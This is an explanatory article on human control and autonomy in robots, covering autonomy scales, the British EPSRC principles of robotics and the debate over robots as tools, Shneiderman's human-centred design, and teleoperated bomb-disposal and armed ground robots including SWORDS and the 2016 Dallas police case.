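# Human control and autonomy in military, domestic and companion robots

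## What human control of a robot means

Human control of a robot is a person's power to direct what it does and to stop it. Most robots that work outside factories are under some form of human control. A soldier drives a bomb-disposal robot from a distance while watching its camera feed. The owner of a robot vacuum starts it, leaves the room, and pulls it out when it jams under the sofa. In a care home, a staff member hands a robotic pet to a resident and puts it away afterwards. Autonomy, by contrast, is the extent to which a robot works without a person's help. Much of the research on people and robots concerns how much a robot should do by itself, who can interrupt it, and who decides what it is for.

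*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism "with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Both definitions are unchanged in the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025). Under these definitions, a mechanical arm that a person steers by remote control is a "robotic device" but not a robot, so some of the machines that police forces and armies call robots would not qualify. People still commonly call such machines robots, and researchers write freely of "teleoperated robots".

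ISO defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks in personal or professional use, such as cleaning, carrying, inspection and surveillance. It classes industrial and medical robots separately and has no class for companion robots, whose main use is social contact, comfort or conversation. A home robot can both bring the post and chat, so its main use has to determine whether it is called a service robot or a companion robot.

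A robot's operator is whoever directs or supervises it at a given moment. In ISO's 2021 vocabulary, the operator starts, monitors and stops the robot; the 2025 draft adds changing its parameters and program. The operator may be neither the owner nor the user. If a technician in another city drives a customer's robot through the customer's kitchen for an hour, the technician is the operator for that hour, and the customer has less control than ownership implies.

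Operators control robots in several ways. In teleoperation, a person directs the robot's movements from a distance, using its cameras and a control device such as a joystick. In shared control, the person's commands and the robot's own computed actions together determine the movement, as when a driver steers and the robot adjusts the path to avoid a wall. In supervisory control, the robot carries out the task itself while a person sets the goal, watches and can intervene. An intervention is any moment when a person takes over, corrects or stops a robot that was acting by itself. A robot has operational autonomy if it can carry out a given task in a given setting without human help.

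### Who senses, who plans, who acts

Three psychologists, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), made the most detailed attempt to classify these arrangements. *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* proposes a scale for service robots, which they had worked out at greater length in a technical report, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. They start from the position that a robot has autonomy only with respect to a task and a place, and so reject the question "is this robot autonomous?" The Roomba, a robot vacuum, cleans a flat floor by itself. If the task includes picking up toys and emptying the dust bin, it is semi-autonomous at best, and it cannot clean a staircase at all.

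The designer first defines the task, then splits it into sensing (taking in the surroundings), planning (deciding on the goal and the steps) and acting (carrying out the steps). For each part, the designer asks whether the person, the robot or both will do it, and uses the answers to place the robot at one of ten levels.

| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
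| 1. Manual teleoperation | Person | Person | Person | The person does everything through the machine |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Both | The person steers and can ask the robot to help with a movement, such as gripping |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | Both | Person | Both | The person steers; the robot steps in unasked, for example to avoid a collision |
| 4. Batch processing | Both | Person | Robot | The person sets goal and plan; the robot carries them out |
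| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Robot | Both generate plans; the person picks one and orders the robot to execute it |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot does the task; the person monitors it and may step in with a new goal or plan |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | Both | Both | Robot | The robot does the task and asks for help when it runs into difficulty |
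| 8. Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot | The robot does the task; the person watches continuously and can override it |
| 9. Executive control | Robot | Robot, with a goal the person may give | Robot | The person may name an abstract goal; the robot does the rest |
| 10. Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | The robot does the task and no person intervenes |

The division of labour alone distinguishes only seven levels, not ten, because levels 2 and 3 have the same entries, as do levels 5, 6 and 7. The levels within each group differ mostly in who has the initiative: whether the person calls on the robot or the robot steps in, and who chooses the plan or asks for a new one. The scale therefore mixes who does the work with who has a say over it. It is also slightly inconsistent, since the description of level 2 gives all the sensing to the person, while its entry in the table shares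 it between the person and the robot. Beer and colleagues ask readers to treat the levels as approximations along a continuum.

For example, a robot with wheels and one arm might be asked to fetch a glass of water from the kitchen. At level 1, the operator finds the glass through the robot's camera, drives the robot to the counter, closes the gripper, holds the glass under the tap and drives the robot back. The robot provides the motors and a video feed. If the picture freezes, the robot cannot continue on its own.

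At level 3 the operator still steers and chooses the glass. But the robot's sensors now detect the edge of the counter, and the robot changes course by itself when the operator drives too close. The operator and the software both determine the robot's path, so this is shared control as defined above. Beer and colleagues use the term differently, for levels 6 and 7, where the robot does all the moving.

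At level 8, the person asks for water and watches the robot find a glass, plan a route, pick up the glass, fill it and bring it back. If the robot reaches for a crystal goblet, the person can stop it and tell it to take a plastic cup. The robot is then working at a lower level, because the person is helping to plan the task again. The level can change many times during one errand, which researchers call adjustable autonomy. Two design problems are choosing what should trigger a change and making sure the person notices it.

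Supervising a robot can be difficult even when it has little autonomy. Beer and colleagues describe a case study by Stubbs, Wettergreen and Hinds of a science team whose remote robot searched a desert for signs of life at three levels of autonomy. The team had a different problem at each level. At the low level they did not understand what the robot could perceive, at the middle level they had trouble telling what it was doing, and at the high level they could not tell why it had made particular decisions. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds, a robot helped people to assemble Lego, and those who perceived it as more autonomous blamed themselves less for mistakes. A person who can override a robot at level 8 can therefore still supervise it poorly, because they do not understand it or no longer feel responsible for it.

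*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a laboratory system close to the water example, in which a user commands assistive kitchen robots with an eye tracker and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest of three levels, the user steers and selects objects by eye and triggers each action by EEG. At the middle level, the user only looks at a landmark and the robot drives there itself. At the top level, called "Full Automation", the user selects a food or drink and the robot does everything else. On the scale of Beer and colleagues, this is nearer to executive control than to full autonomy, since the user still says what they want. A scale that runs up to "full" autonomy should specify where the robot's task comes from, but neither this three-level scale nor level 10 of Beer and colleagues' scale does.

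### Six kinds of autonomy

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that the problem is measuring autonomy on a single scale at all. They reviewed 500 research papers from four major venues in the field. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, without a stated or implied definition. Of the 235 that did define robot autonomy, 178 meant the absence of a human operator. Researchers also use the word for reasoning, freedom of movement and unscripted behaviour, and Kim and colleagues think these different meanings explain some contradictory results. One study found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy rises, and another found that they trust it less. The first appears to have varied how often a human intervened, and the second how much thinking the robot seemed to do. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation with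 an experiment, but it shows how both findings could be true.

Kim and colleagues also object to how autonomy is calculated. A common measure, which Beer and colleagues describe, takes the percentage of time $A$ that the robot works by itself and the percentage $I$ that a person controls it, with $A + I = 100$. A robot that selects a medicine and hands it over, but needs a person to direct it around the building, might score 75 and 25. Under this measure, any increase in the robot's autonomy reduces the person's control, but Kim and colleagues hold that the two vary independently. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones can both keep an operator busy, though the drones do a great deal by themselves and the teleoperated robot does nearly nothing. A robot that wanders at random is low on both, since it pursues no goal and needs no operator.

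An easier repair would be to keep the scale but apply it to each subtask. *Autonomy*, a page of an online survey of human-robot interaction, reports Miller and Parasuraman's point that a single level for a whole task is an average over its subtasks, and that such scales are more useful when applied separately to each one. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, examines robots function by function, and Beer and colleagues partly do the same with their three columns. Rating subtasks separately avoids the averaging, but it does not answer Kim and colleagues, because even for a single subtask, such as driving to the tap, "no operator" and "working towards a goal" are still different facts.

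The taxonomy has six forms of autonomy. Three apply while the robot is running. Operational autonomy is the degree to which the human operator is not involved. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally. Shared autonomy is the degree to which person and robot are both involved on purpose, either at the same time or in turns, which correspond to the two usages of "shared control" noted above. The fourth form, non-deterministic autonomy, is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour in advance. A robot that replays a fixed route to the tap has less of it than one that receives only the destination. The last two forms describe what the robot does with its freedom. Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning, deciding and learning. Physical autonomy covers movement and energy, so a drone that recharges itself has much more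 physical autonomy than a robot in a pen.

Some of these forms of autonomy are better established than others. Kim and colleagues concede that they do not know how to measure non-deterministic autonomy, because a robot's programming determines its actions in any given situation, even if the robot looks flexible. Only three of the papers they reviewed used "autonomy" in the intentional sense.

### Ability, permission and goals

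Goal-setting autonomy, the ability to choose which goals to pursue, does not exactly match any of the six forms. Intentional autonomy is the closest, but Kim and colleagues attribute a high degree of it to a good game-playing robot, which did not choose winning as its goal. They mention goal-setting under cognitive autonomy, along with several other faculties. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* makes the distinction clearer with two terms from earlier work: self-sufficiency is the capability to perform a task without outside help, and self-directedness is the capability to choose one's own goals. The water robot can be fully self-sufficient without being self-directed at all.

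The more broadly a person phrases a goal, the more the robot appears to set goals of its own. If the instruction is "bring me water", a robot that picks the blue glass over the green one is choosing a means. A robot that brings water unasked seems to have set its own goal, but if its owner once told it to make sure she drinks enough, it is still choosing a means to her broader goal. The test is whether repeatedly asking what an action is for leads back to a person. Appearances are a poor guide to this. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to see intentions in robots that operate independently, including robot vacuums, but regard a teleoperated robot as a tool, which is how the British principles of robotics class all robots. Disobedience is rare in the research. Among the 500 papers, Kim and colleagues found one that made use of a robot's ability to disregard human commands.

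Permission is also separate from ability. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends that hospitals report what a robot can sense, plan or execute separately from who sets its goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides it and remains accountable. A robot may be able to carry a full glass upstairs while its owner forbids it to use the stairs. Such rules make up its operating limits, which are the tasks, places and conditions in which it may act without help. An older ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan, reproduced in *Autonomy*, mostly describes permission. At the fifth step the computer acts if the human approves, at the sixth the human has a limited time to veto, and at the tenth the computer acts and ignores the human. The three categories in US policy on autonomous weapons also depend on what an operator must still decide. Neither the policy nor Sheridan's scale measures how well the machine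 performs, and a robot can be permitted to do more than its abilities justify.

The reasons for keeping a person in control are mostly practical, and evidence from working robots can support or refute each one. Perception is unreliable outside the laboratory, and in failure logs that Beer and colleagues cite, robots in field use broke down about ten times as often as research robots. Some errors are too serious to risk, since a robot that misjudges an obstacle may only bump into it, while one that chooses the wrong medicine can kill the patient. Someone has to answer for the outcome, at work and in law, and because nobody can hold a robot to account, the people responsible must be able to notice and correct its errors. Many users also want to decide for themselves. Older adults in one survey preferred a human to choose their medication even where they would let a robot deliver it, and the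 interviews in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* suggest a similar preference.

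## The British principles of robotics

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), invited engineers, lawyers, artists, social scientists and people from industry to a retreat on robots in society. The group wrote five rules for the people who design, build and use robots, and the EPSRC put them online in 2011. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) published them in print for the first time, with minor corrections.

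Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the funders, who had not asked for any rules, wanted a discussion because they feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics wanted something to show for their time, and spent much of the final day drafting. The rules are partly public relations, and one of the seven accompanying messages is a promise to contact journalists who print erroneous accounts of robots. But Bryson, a computer scientist who co-wrote the rules, credits the participants with two ideas that go well beyond reassurance: robots are not legally responsible for anything, and nobody should deceive users about what robots can do.

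The group began with Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws and rejected them. Under those laws a robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues object that no robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, and that even people get confused about what instructions mean. Their main objection is that Asimov addressed the robot, when only the people who make and use robots can be the subjects of a law. In plain words, their own rules are:

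1. Do not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible. Design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and with people's rights and freedoms, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Design them by processes that make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects. Do not design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and make it plain that they are machines.
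5. Make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The exception in the weapons rule was a compromise. According to Bryson, most of the people present had pacifist leanings, but robots were already used as weapons, and the group came to think that opening with a principle everyone knew to be false would reduce its influence. The exception leaves armed forces free to set their own limits, as the United States does in its policy on autonomous weapons. In a 2023 note, Bryson reads the rule as a ban on lethal police robots, on the grounds that police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend. But the rule mentions neither police nor war, and a government could describe some police work as national security. Silicon Valley Robotics removed the exception when it adapted the rules, in a version published by the robotics news site Robohub.

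If a robot breaks the law, Boden and colleagues hold one or more people legally and morally responsible, though they accept that it may be hard to find out who. The designer may have made an error, the user may have modified the robot, or a parent may have left a child alone with it. Boden and colleagues therefore suggest a register of robots like the one Britain keeps for cars. It would give an injured person somewhere to start, though it would not settle who pays. They mention the off-switch, the most basic means of human control, only once, as an example of how a designer might respect the rights of someone whose care robot collects data about them day and night.

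The group found the rule against deception the hardest to phrase. Boden and colleagues do not object to a toy that seems affectionate, but they worry that once an owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them. They would guarantee users a way to "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot is and what it is for. The plain-language version of the rule is narrower than the semi-legal one because it forbids only the use of an illusion to exploit people and does not require transparency itself.

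None of the five rules limits how much a robot may do by itself. A robot could clean a hospital all night without an operator and comply with all five. The commentary on the rules takes for granted that a robot has no goal-setting autonomy, describing robots as "just tools, designed to achieve goals and desires that humans specify". The reasons for that view come from an earlier essay by one of the people who wrote the rules.

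### Why Bryson wants robots to be servants

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explains that by "slaves" she means servants that people own, and that robots can be servants without being persons. She told the podcast Imaginary Worlds, in the episode *The Robot Uprising*, that she chose the title to attract attention after her earlier attempts to make the point had gone unnoticed. She was responding to colleagues who, in the 1990s, told her unasked that it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot that did not work.

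Bryson argues that because people design, build, own and operate robots, they also decide what robots want, either directly by programming goals or indirectly by specifying how a robot will learn. She concludes that a robot has no complaint of its own about serving. It cannot be frustrated unless somebody gives it goals it cannot meet, and it cannot mind being frustrated unless somebody programs it to find frustration distressing. An owner might want a robot to detect and report ill-treatment, but it can do so without suffering.

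Bryson then considers the harms of treating such a machine as a person. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and time spent on a robot may replace time with friends or family. For institutions, the danger is misplaced blame. Bryson describes an unstaffed railway station where an early Sunday train fails to stop, and nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi to the airport. The railway company has saved a salary and lowered what passengers can expect of it. An army that speaks of robots making ethical decisions on the battlefield could similarly shift responsibility from the chain of command to the machine.

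Bryson also uses these disadvantages to answer the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In her account, Dennett would grant the rights of an agent to anything best understood as acting on intentions, because trivialising a sentient being is worse than being too generous. Bryson replies that being too generous also has disadvantages for people.

Bryson (2015) concludes in *Clones should not be slaves* that people should not manufacture beings with moral claims, because people will own whatever they manufacture and nobody should own such a being. She wants builders to back up a robot's memory off-site, mass-produce its body, avoid a human shape where they can, and give the owner access to the program as well as the friendly interface. Nobody should then hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a burning building.

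The claim that people decide what robots want is open to doubt, because a company that trains a robot on recordings causes its behaviour without choosing each part of it. Boden and colleagues concede that robots may learn, and that users may make them do things their designers did not foresee. This barely affects the argument about responsibility, since dog owners are responsible for dogs whose desires they did not design. But it makes it harder to infer control from ownership, because a person can own a robot and be liable for it, yet be unable to predict what it will do.

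The evidence for the social harms is also weak. Bryson infers them from a general decline in social life during the twentieth century and from the spread of television and computer games. She also accepts that a close bond with a robot might do some isolated people more good than harm.

### Are robots just tools?

Tony Prescott, a psychologist at Sheffield and a director of a company that develops companion robots, accepts that most present robots are little more than tools. But in *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) objects that the British group moves from the modest statement that robots are tools to the claim that they are nothing else, which would exclude them from any other category. A companion is somebody, usually a person or an animal, with whom one has a reciprocal emotional bond. Whether a robot could be both a tool and a companion is an open question, and he thinks the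 principles settle it by definition.

He separates what a robot is from how people see it. Different combinations of the two raise different ethical problems, and he thinks the principles cover only one of them.

| | People see just a tool | People see a mind |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is just a tool | Designers may mislead people about what it is (the case the principles cover) | People may value it as a companion or think that it suffers, however plainly it is a machine |
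| The robot has some mental capacities | People may mistreat it without knowing | People have to live alongside a new kind of being |

There is good evidence for the top right-hand case. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a simple animation of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as living beings with motives. Owners of Sony's robot dog, Aibo, have mourned their machines. Prescott concludes that it may be naive to expect a visible barcode or an exposed motor to determine how people treat a robot.

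Some philosophers, including Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, go further and base a robot's moral standing on the relations people form with it rather than on what happens inside it. On this view, an Aibo that people mourn might have some claim on them because of its place in their lives. Prescott does not go that far, but he finds a South Korean proposal to outlaw wilful damage to robots less strange when he considers how people see robots rather than what robots are.

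Defenders of the tool view can answer most of these objections. Bryson doubts that a companion robot has to deceive people to comfort them, because people become deeply involved with fictional characters without believing in them, but she says the question is one for experiment. Prescott makes the same comparison with films and plays. Both therefore allow that someone can love a robot dog while knowing what it is. The remaining dispute is whether this knowledge changes how much time and money the person spends on the dog, which neither of them has tested.

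Bryson's *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* argues that societies must decide, and cannot discover, whether an artificial system deserves moral standing, because they construct both their machines and their ethics. Bryson can therefore agree with the relational philosophers that standing comes from society and still urge society to withhold it. A problem with the relational view is that if attachment conferred standing, a manufacturer could raise a robot's standing by giving it bigger eyes, which is close to the manipulation that the rule against deception is meant to prevent. An owner's grief is a reason to be considerate to the owner, but this consideration does not require any duty to the robot.

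The tool view is harder to defend for the bottom row of the table. Prescott cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that engineers could unknowingly build a robot that suffers. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that the possibility of conscious AI deserves to be taken seriously, because prominent theories attribute consciousness to certain kinds of information processing and, for all anyone knows, future systems might have them. Bryson's instruction not to build beings with moral claims is sensible, but builders can follow it only if they know which features create such claims. This is no reason to treat a present-day vacuum cleaner as a person, but it does mean that "robots are just tools" is a policy that builders might fail to follow.

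In April 2016, Britain's main society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical Principles of Robotics*, report that participants hotly debated whether a robot could be more than a machine, voted on fourteen proposed changes or additions, and agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* criticises the lack of a clear definition of a robot and finds the rules better suited to present machines than to future ones. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, observes that it may be hard to identify exactly which task a robot performs in a complex system of people and machines, which matters because replacing a person with a robot can change who seems responsible.

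The 2017 reprint left the five rules unchanged, but other bodies had begun to use them. The British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, incorporates them and lists deception as a hazard. A draft report to the European Parliament contained a code of conduct that made humans the responsible agents, which Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* welcomes. But Prescott and Szollosy note that the draft's recommendations might also lead to a legal category of "electronic persons".

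### Can control and automation both be high?

Treating robots as tools settles who is responsible for them, but it does not explain how a person keeps control of a tool that does nearly all the work. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also regards computers as tools. He rejects the idea that they are teammates and questions IBM's advice to designers that a system should "endear itself to the user". In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he blames Sheridan's ten-step scale for the belief that more automation must mean less human control. He plots the two on separate axes instead. An airbag is high in automation and low in human control, a piano is the reverse, and a mousetrap is low in both. He usually wants systems to be high in both.

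His example of a phone camera shows how this can work. The screen shows the picture the user would get and updates it as they move or zoom, while the phone sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands and poor light. If it focuses on a bush instead of the friend standing behind it, the user touches the friend's face on the screen to refocus. The user still decides what the picture should show, even though the phone does the technical work. Automation, meaning who does the work, is therefore separate from control, meaning who decides, and Kim and colleagues also treat the two as independent.

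The camera is an easy case, though, because a bad photograph does no harm and the user can take another. Shneiderman's own design rules include quick, reversible actions, but a home robot that has spilled hot soup on someone cannot undo it. For a robot, high control has to include a preview of what it is about to do and enough time for the user to object.

A lift raises a different difficulty. The passenger presses a button, which lights up, watches a display that shows the car approaching, and chooses a floor once inside. The automation does everything else, including coordinating several cars, keeping the doors shut between floors and preventing a fall if a cable breaks. Shneiderman counts this as appropriate human control, and for most passengers it is, because they care only about the floor. But they have no say over speed, route or stops for other people. In an article in The Next Web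 (2022), Shneiderman describes high automation "for some tasks" and high human control for others that involve creativity or personal preference. That sounds like the old trade-off, made separately for each part of the job. Touching the screen to refocus supports his theory better, because the person and the phone both contribute to the same part.

It also matters which people have control. Shneiderman describes a pump that lets hospital patients squeeze a trigger for pain relief. His preferred design uses sensors and machine learning to choose the dose, blocks overdoses, and reports to a control centre that watches hundreds of pumps. Patients have more say than with a fixed drip, but the hospital can still overrule them. He defends such limits as protection against excessive human control, like the lock that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut while it is hot. A single axis for "human control"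 doesn't show that the patient, the hospital and the manufacturer can each gain control at another's expense.

Some systems, such as an inflating airbag, act too fast for anyone to supervise. Shneiderman puts pacemakers and defensive weapons in the same region of his chart as airbags, where designers must rely on testing beforehand and monitoring afterwards. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that the problem extends well beyond such devices, because autonomous systems now act faster than people can react and in ways people often cannot understand, which makes direct supervision impossible. They therefore hold that meaningful human control requires people to understand the system, be able to intervene in time, and be able to trace responsibility afterwards. By that standard, an override button alone does not count as high control. Boeing 737 MAX pilots could override the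 system involved in two fatal crashes, but Shneiderman recounts that the aircraft's manual did not describe the system and nobody had trained them to switch it off.

Even a well-informed person may lose the ability to intervene. People lose skills they do not use and struggle to stay alert when they have little to do, and Shneiderman lists both as unsolved problems. Both get worse as automation improves, so human control and autonomy are not fully independent over time. A robot that starts high on both can drift towards lower control even if its code does not change. Shneiderman also concedes that objective measures of control and autonomy do not yet exist, which makes it hard to show that any given robot is high on both.

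Shneiderman's later advice is more modest and easier to apply. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) recommends letting people decide how much control they want for each task. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise bases the right balance on context, such as whether an action has to be quick or the person needs to learn. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) applies his framework to robots that guide blind people, and cites earlier work in which no single mode of autonomy was best in every situation. For example, a blind traveller may be content to follow the robot down an empty corridor but want to direct it in a crowded shop.

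## Bomb-disposal and armed ground robots

Bomb-disposal robots, like Shneiderman's piano, are high in human control and low in automation. Two popular models in the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were iRobot's PackBot and Foster-Miller's TALON. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by a US Army officer at the Naval War College, reports that the American military sent at least 6,000 ground robots to the two countries. PackBot and TALON weigh 50 to 100 pounds (23 to 45 kg), so soldiers can carry them, and they travel at up to about six miles (10 km) an hour.

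### How an operator drives the robot

The operator stays behind cover with a portable control unit that has a screen and joysticks or switches. The robot's cameras send video to the screen, and the control unit sends the operator's commands to the motors. The robot turns when one of its two tracks runs faster than the other. The arm takes more skill to control because it has several joints and a gripper. The operator may have to move the joints one at a time while judging depth from a flat picture. On a typical job, the operator drives the robot up to the object, looks at it from several sides and lifts whatever covers it, then pulls out a part or leaves a small explosive charge to destroy the object.

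On Beer and colleagues' scale, this is manual teleoperation. Shay's example of a robot that also stops by itself a few inches from a wall would count as assisted teleoperation.

Commands and video travel by radio or through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the robot. Gilmore (2006), in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, describes a bomb-disposal sergeant driving TALON from up to half a mile away. Shay reports that the distance shrinks to a few dozen yards in a city because concrete, stone and steel weaken the radio signal. Walls and jammers do not affect a cable, but it can snag or break, and its length limits how far the robot can go.

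If the communication link drops, the operator can no longer see through the robot's cameras or steer it. The safest response for a bomb-disposal robot is usually to stop, since a robot that kept following its last command could drive into the bomb. But the team then has a stopped robot beside a live bomb. They can move closer to recover the signal, send a second robot, or walk up to the bomb themselves, which the robot was meant to help them avoid.

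Teleoperation suits bomb disposal because the robot's main purpose is to keep soldiers away from an explosion, which requires no autonomy. Improvised bombs also vary, and their makers can change the design once they learn how soldiers disarm it. Software that handled one device correctly might fail on the next, and pulling the wrong wire can kill people nearby. An operator who sees something unfamiliar can stop and ask a colleague. Automating the driving would save little, because the work is slow anyway and a specialist has to be there to identify the object.

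Driving through a camera is still much harder than driving from a seat, partly because of delay. Between the moment an obstacle comes into view and the moment the robot begins to stop, the robot travels a distance

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{command}})$$

where $v$ is its speed and the three times are those the video takes to arrive, the operator takes to react, and the command takes to return. Shay works through the case of an operator in the United States who controls a robot overseas by satellite. The video and the command each take about a quarter of a second. At a slow walking pace of three feet per second, the robot covers 18 inches (46 cm) even if the operator reacts instantly. At six miles an hour, with half a second to react, it would cover nearly nine feet (2.7 m). Inside a building or tunnel that is enough to hit a bomb just around a corner. The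 pilot of a Predator drone can work from another continent because a mountain is visible from far away. A ground robot's operator has to be nearby, often within reach of the same enemy.

The cameras add to the difficulty because they have lower resolution and a narrower field of view than the human eye. An operator looking straight ahead may not see the rubble beside the left track, and the flat picture can hide a slope that a driver on board would feel. Turning the camera to check takes time, and meanwhile the operator is not looking where the robot is going. Shay adds that operators have to watch their own surroundings, since they may be in danger too.

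### How often the robots failed, and how many people they needed

These machines broke down often. Carlson and Murphy's *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) used in the military and in urban search and rescue. The average time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours, and in one field test 35 failures occurred in 32 days. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of $t$ hours without one is $e^{-t/M}$, where $M$ is that average time. For a two-hour mission, the chance is about 72% if $M$ is 6 hours and 90% if $M$ is 20 hours.

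The main source of failures differed between studies. In one, half of the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects, and in another 54% were in the control system. Carlson and Murphy also list short radio range and too little bandwidth for video among the common causes. Both problems come from teleoperation, so a robot that could drive itself would suffer less from them. But it would also depend more on its control system, so these figures do not show that autonomy would have made the robots more reliable overall.

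Failures ranged from nuisances to the loss of the robot. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, a thesis that examines 44 representative failures, Carlson (2004) found that crews could repair two-thirds of the failures from two of its studies on the spot, but in another study 94% of failures stopped the robot's task until someone fixed the robot. Among human errors, slips such as pressing the wrong switch were more common than mistakes, in which the operator correctly carries out a bad plan. Better controls can prevent slips without making the robot more autonomous. These data are more than twenty years old, and the averages depend on what each study counted as a failure, so they are a poor guide to the reliability of today's robots.

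TALON had a reputation for toughness, which came partly from its manufacturer, Foster-Miller. In the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, the company's Robert Quinn describes a TALON that was blown off the roof of a vehicle and into a river by a roadside bomb. Soldiers opened the control unit, which was full of shrapnel holes, and drove the robot out of the water.

The robots reduced the danger to soldiers but not the number needed. Shay writes that each robot needed its own operator, and that an army with robots might need more people than one without, since someone also has to repair them. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) had already found that unmanned ground and air systems needed many more technicians than manned ones. Research programmes were trying to let one person run several robots, but according to Shay,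 no army unit had such a system in 2010.

### SWORDS, the armed TALON

Foster-Miller and army engineers fitted a TALON robot with a machine gun in about six months, for about $2 million. They called it SWORDS, short for Special Weapons Observation Remote Direct-Action System, and each one cost $200,000. The Los Angeles Times reported that the gun fired only when the operator pressed a button after identifying a target on the video. The army sent three to Iraq in June 2007. It had approved another 80 but lacked the money for them, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007).

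The three robots never fired in combat, and sources disagree about why. In 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the army had withdrawn them after a gun moved without a command. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reports that the army's programme manager replied that SWORDS was still in Iraq, and that Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. Two years later, Shay still described the test as halted. Quinn gave the most specific account, saying that army leaders were uncomfortable about sending the robots on combat missions and had put them in fixed positions. If a mobile weapon could not move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod". Shay quotes an army statement that soldiers used the robots for surveillance and guard duty, which is compatible with Quinn's account.

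Foster-Miller admitted that its SWORDS robot had made three uncommanded movements, all before it passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another, and the company responded by duplicating the wiring and soldering every connection twice. The third happened in a test on a 45-degree slope. After two and a half hours the motor began to overheat, the robot automatically shut it off as intended, and the robot slid down the hill. There is no independent account of these incidents, but they show a limit of the safeguard stressed by Foster-Miller's spokesperson, who said SWORDS was "not an autonomous vehicle" and could not shoot anyone without orders. A firing button leaves the decision to shoot with a person, but it does not prevent a loose wire from swinging the gun towards friendly soldiers or an automatic shutoff from letting the robot slide.

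According to Quinn, the army also had no tactics for armed ground robots and could not develop any until it had enough of them to train with. Foster-Miller's new owner, QinetiQ, later built a more heavily armed successor called MAARS.

Shay opposed using armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, even with a human making every decision to fire. She argued that soldiers there already found it hard to tell insurgents from civilians, and that an operator who sees less through a camera is more likely to shoot the wrong person. She also thought that sending an armed machine into someone's home would lose the trust of the population the army was trying to win over, and that soldiers have a duty to accept some risk on behalf of civilians. Defenders of armed robots can reply that an operator whose own life is not at stake can wait and look again, because losing a robot is better than killing a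 civilian by mistake. Shay's best answer is that this operator would be a few dozen yards away and might well be in danger. That distance depends on the radio's range, so better links weaken her argument about mistaken targets, but not her other two objections.

### The Dallas police, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot at police officers during a protest march in Dallas, killed five of them and took cover in a college building. Hours of negotiation failed. Early the next morning the police attached about a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, which killed him. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have exposed his officers to grave danger. News organisations widely reported the killing as the first by American police using a robot. A grand jury later declined to indict the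 officers involved.

The robot did nothing by itself. Police chose the target, built the charge, steered the robot to it and decided when to detonate. The engineering was barely new, since bomb-disposal robots regularly carry explosives to destroy bombs. The killing was controversial for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

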